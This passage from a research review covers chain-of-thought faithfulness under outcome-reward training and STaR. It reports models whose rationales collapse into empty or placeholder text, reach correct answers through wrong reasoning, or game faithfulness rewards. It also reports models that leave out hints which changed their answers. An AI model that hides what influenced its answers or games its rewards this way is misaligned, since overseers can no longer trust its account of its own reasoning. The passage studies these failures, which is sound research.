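Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved much. On sudoku, the trained model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers by ensuring each row, column and block contained every digit once. On another number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

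To find out whether the rationales were helping, Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to answer immediately. The model trained with rationales scored on average 5.3 points lower than the one trained without them on tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, but 18 points higher on tasks where either measure ended higher. Low values on both measures therefore seem to identify tasks that the model could learn without writing a rationale.

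Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks, meaning the rationale became a less accurate guide to the model's answer. Large gains may require reasoning that the model can't do without writing it down, in which case the outcome reward would favour useful rationales. The hardest MATH problems roughly fit this pattern, with accuracy rising from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

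Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also found that dependence on the rationale varies with difficulty. They took rationales that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. They used different kinds of corruption on the two sets, but the kind used on BIG-Bench Hard still led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K.

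A model that recovers from one bad step may still need the other steps, or it may recalculate the bad step from the question. Cobbe and colleagues' fine-tuning results show that rationales help on GSM8K.

Neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures whether the reasoning is right. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. Yu and colleagues print this rationale as an example of the longer, more detailed ones that training produced. A checking model could probably recover 4.5 from it, but the rationale is a flawed positive because it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

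### Two remedies

The first remedy is a little fine-tuning on good rationales before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these rationales without the final answers, then trained it with the outcome reward as before.

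| Rationales used for fine-tuning | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without fine-tuning and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Part of this gain probably comes from o3-mini's solution methods, which the smaller model might not have found by itself.

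The second remedy needs no outside rationales. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome reward} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{reward} = \text{outcome reward} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR}$$

Yu and colleagues estimated causal importance from ten cuts per rationale to save computation. Rewarding either causal importance or the sufficiency score (SR) generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Accuracy rose more slowly at first with the causal-importance reward. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with.

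A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its rationale. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also deleting any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and sufficiency still improved. A model could also raise its causal-importance reward by becoming worse at answering early, without reasoning any better.

Some of the printed rationales also suggest that the rewards encourage detail more than correctness. One task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The model trained for causal importance filled two lists with about 40 unexplained numbers, such as 992 and 210, and answered 557.

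### Hints that the rationale leaves out

Even a rationale that leads to the answer may omit what influenced the model's choice. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt, usually pointing to a wrong choice, and selecting the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. R1's rate varied greatly with the kind of hint. It acknowledged the influence of a black square next to the suggested choice in 25% of cases, and that of an answer inserted as if R1 had given it earlier in 6%.

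Chua and Evans suggest that the difference between R1 and ordinary models may come from training. Developers usually train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, and it may give a confident explanation a higher score than an admission that a professor's opinion decided the answer. When GPT-4o stood in for a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that left out the hint. R1's training relied mainly on outcome rewards, which don't penalise a model for mentioning the hint.

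A larger study found higher rates of acknowledgement, but they also varied widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. A judge model classified the rationale as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also differed by type of hint. It was 35.5% for a statement that the model had chosen the same answer before, and 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

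These rates depend on the judge, the wording of the hint, and which text is checked. A different set of automatic checks gave an average of 82.6% for the same cases. R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study that used less explicit hints. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) showed in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention a hint the model was given. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the rationale. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original rationale raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving out the hint but using the rationale the model wrote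 with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In this example, the hint works mostly through the rationale, even if the rationale never mentions it.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. When the hint gave the answer in a data label, the direct effect was usually larger. A manual check found that the judge used to detect mentions of the hint missed most of them, so some of these rationales may have disclosed the hint. Still, the results show why disclosure and causal importance need separate tests.

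### What carries over to STaR

These training results all come from reinforcement learning, but STaR's filter, like an outcome reward, checks only whether the final answer is correct. If a model can answer without its rationale, the filter keeps rationales the model didn't use as readily as ones it did. For example, a model given the correct answer as a hint can copy it instead of deriving it from the rationale.

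STaR has also been compared with training on answers alone. GPT-J did better with rationales, which Zelikman and colleagues take as evidence that writing one improves the answer. The improvement is an average, so it doesn't show which rationales mattered. On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR did worse than training on answers alone, so the value of the rationales seems to depend on the task, as in the ReasoningGym experiment.

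The collapse into empty text may apply less well to STaR. GRPO keeps updating the same model, so a small drift towards vaguer rationales can build up. STaR restarts from the original model each round, which may limit this drift. Restarting didn't, however, stop GPT-J's written steps for addition from becoming meaningless at higher temperatures.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning alone makes answers depend more on rationales, because Yu and colleagues' first remedy followed it with reinforcement learning. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that RLVR strengthened the causal link between reasoning and answer, while models distilled from a reasoning model still had the weaknesses of ordinary models. Distillation uses another model's rationales, though, so this result is only weak evidence about STaR.

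Rationalization raises a disclosure problem because developers delete the hint before training, so the training text leaves out something that influenced the answer. Khanna and colleagues also discarded rationales that mentioned the supplied answer. This makes sense when the aim is to teach a model to solve problems without a hint, but it means the model never trains on an example that acknowledges one. None of these studies tested whether such training makes a model less likely to disclose hints later.

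Causal importance and sufficiency can be calculated for a single attempt, so developers could add them to the answer filter and discard attempts with correct answers but low scores. This might remove rationales that have no effect on the answer or contain no real reasoning. It would probably still keep flawed rationales that reach the correct answer by coincidence, such as the one that used a triangle with the same area as the square.
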